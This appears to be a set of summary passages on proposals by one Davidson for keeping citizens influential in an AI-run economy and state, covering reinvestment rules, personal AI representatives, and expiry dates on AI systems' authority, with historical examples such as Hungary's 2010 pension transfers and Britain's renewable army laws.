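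The rule about interest has a flaw, because owners who spend their returns hold a shrinking share of total wealth as others reinvest theirs. In an economy that grows by 5% a year, the share held by people who spent all their returns would halve about every 14 years. If they had to reinvest half of a 5% return, their share would halve in nearly 29 years. To keep people influential, the rule would have to make them reinvest enough for their wealth to grow almost as fast as the economy, leaving them little to spend in the early years.

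Governments have also taken property that belonged to individuals. Around the end of 2010, Hungary threatened members of private pension funds with the loss of future state pension rights if they stayed. About 97% moved back to the state system, along with savings worth about $14 billion. This happened even though these people could still work, strike and vote. Individual ownership is probably more durable than a yearly payment, but it depends on courts that would rule against the government and a government that would obey them.

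Davidson thinks many problems of overseeing an automated state could be solved if everyone had a **personal AI representative** that followed politics and actively represented their political interests. It could read every proposed law, object to harmful ones and work out compromises with other people's representatives. People could also use their representatives to act together. For example, ten million workers could each instruct theirs to commit them to a strike only if nine million others did the same, so nobody would have to go first.

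The representatives would help most while a strike still mattered. Later, they might establish within an hour that 80% of citizens opposed a law, but a government that didn't need those citizens could pass it anyway. Whoever owned the computers running the representatives could also change them or switch them off.

Trust is another difficulty. Davidson describes how one country's AI might have to inspect another's before the two countries could make a binding agreement. The second country would refuse to open its systems to an inspector it had not checked itself, so neither inspection could begin. A citizen's AI representative could have the same problem with the government's AI. Personal representatives could help citizens use the leverage they already have more effectively, but would be a poor substitute for that leverage.

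**Rules with expiry dates** return authority to people if nobody acts. Suppose a law lets AI systems set hospital budgets for five years, after which the authority returns to human officials unless parliament renews it. Supporters would have to win a vote every five years to keep the arrangement, and opponents could end it by blocking a single renewal.

The British Crown was subject to a rule of this kind. From 1689, the law that allowed the army to punish mutiny usually expired after a year unless Parliament renewed it, and Parliament still has to renew the legal basis of the armed forces at least every five years. The rule lasted because letting the law expire would have caused trouble for the king, who needed a disciplined army and Parliament's money to pay it.

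Lawmakers have removed other expiry dates. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Congress gave the government new surveillance powers and set 16 of them to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of those 16 permanent.

An expiry date on an AI system's authority would have no effect if nobody could do without the system. If no official remembered how to set a hospital budget, letting the law that grants the authority lapse would put patients at risk, and parliament would renew it every time. People would have to stay able to do the work themselves, for example by running the hospitals without AI for one week a year. This would be expensive, and a government short of money would be tempted to cancel it, particularly after several years without problems.
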